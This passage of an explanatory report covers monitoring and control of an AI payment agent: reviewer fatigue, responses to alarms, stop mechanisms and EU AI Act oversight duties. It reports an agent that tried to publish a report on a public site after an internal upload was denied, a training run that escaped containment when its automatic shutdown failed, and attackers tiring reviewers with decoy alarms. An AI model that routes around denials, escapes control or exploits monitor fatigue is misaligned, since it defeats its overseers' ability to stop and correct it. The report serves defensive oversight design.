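Although the most sensitive setting flags the most harm, it stops the least. If two clerks shared the 48 alarms, both would stay under the limit, so they would stop all 8.3 harmful calls. At $8,000 a call, stopping one extra call each day would easily pay for the second clerk.

Turan's own simulation used 125 deliberately difficult coding actions and the same limit. In it, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, and 42% got through when 64% of all actions were sent. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The company can estimate its clerks' fatigue curve by planting frauds and recording how often the clerks catch them early and late in the day.

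An attacker may also try to tire reviewers by setting off many harmless alarms before a harmful action. When alarms rise suddenly, the company should therefore slow the agent down or bring in more reviewers, and never lower the standard of review.

### Responding to an alarm

The company has five main responses to an alarm, and it can use several of them at once.

| Response | In the Harlow case | Suits | Main risk |
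|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the action and let the agent try another way | The agent leaves the invoice unpaid and starts the next one | Overeagerness and honest mistakes | The next attempt may be worse |
| Ask a person | A clerk phones Harlow Paper on a number already on file | Cases where the record lacks a key fact | Delay and habitual approval |
| Pause the agent | The agent makes no payments until someone has reviewed its run | A pattern across several invoices | Honest suppliers wait |
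| Revoke its access | The gateway refuses its calls and the company cancels its login | Signs of hijacking or deliberate harm | Some work may stop halfway |
| Undo the action | A clerk restores account 2207 and asks the bank for the money | Changes that people can reverse | The money may be gone |

Denying an action takes the least effort of any response because it often requires no human involvement. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, and that path may be no better. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The upload had failed because of an ordinary error, but a denial can also lead an agent to try alternatives like this.

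Auto mode stops such a search by returning to manual approval after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session. The payment company should adjust these limits before using them. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an honest agent that ran all day as one session would reach 20 mistaken denials after about 5,000 calls, around midday. A clerk would then have to approve its actions by hand, which the monitor was meant to avoid. A limit of two denials per invoice would catch persistent attempts and let the agent continue with other suppliers.

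If the agent seems hijacked, the company should first revoke its access, since an agent that can still edit vendor records could reverse any repair. Someone should then save a copy of the trace before restoring the account. They should also search the log for other payments to account 9915 and other changes by the same agent, because the fraudster may have impersonated more than one supplier.

Control Room, which covers OpenAI's research jobs, lets the company halt a model's output within 35 seconds. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's services for customers have separate emergency arrangements. A company that runs its payment agent on an OpenAI model therefore still needs its own way to stop the agent, for example at the gateway. Cutting off the model also does not undo its earlier actions, such as a payment that the bank has accepted, or end a script that is already running.

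The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job, and the stop can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

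In two and a half hours, the payment agent would make about 312 payments. If these averaged $8,000 and all were misdirected, the company would lose about $2.5 million after a person had seen the alarm. The clerk who acknowledges an alarm should therefore have to confirm that payments have stopped, and the company should practise this regularly with harmless test payments.

### What checks do to trust

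People tend to disable or bypass checks that annoy them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The payment company can prevent its clerks from switching off the monitor, but under pressure they might pay held invoices through the bank's website instead. If clerks pay many held invoices that way, the alarm threshold is probably too low.

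When a monitor seldom raises an alarm, people can come to assume that nothing is wrong. Suppose clerks used to notice half of all frauds, and the company adds a monitor that misses 17%. If their misses are independent, 8.5% of frauds get past both. If the clerks then stop looking, the figure doubles to 17%. That is still better than the original 50%, but if the monitor missed 60% and the clerks stopped looking, the company would be worse off than before. Planting fake frauds helps by giving clerks something to find in quiet weeks.

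Records used to measure oversight also reveal how individual reviewers perform. The payment log records which clerk approved each payment, how long the decision took and which planted frauds the clerk missed. A manager could use it to check whether 48 alarms a day is too many, or to rank the clerks. Clerks who expect to be ranked have reason to hold every doubtful payment, or to avoid recording that they were unsure. The company can reduce this risk by telling staff what it records and why, reporting results for the team as a whole, and allowing access to individual records only for investigating actual incidents.

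### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those who develop or sell them, to make it possible for people to oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

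The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must:

- give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
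- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review or sets the share of dangerous actions that person must catch. The tester study casts doubt on whether oversight by a clerk with a stop button and 1,000 prompts a day would be "effective", even if it might appear to satisfy a checklist.

The duties do not apply yet. Under new dates set in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the high-risk areas listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives employment and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group, and lifts and toys of the second. Systems on the market by the relevant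 date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An agent that pays company suppliers probably falls outside both groups. If the company used an AI system to evaluate its clerks from the approval log, that system could fall within them, because the employment area includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. EU data protection law already applies to any log that identifies a clerk.
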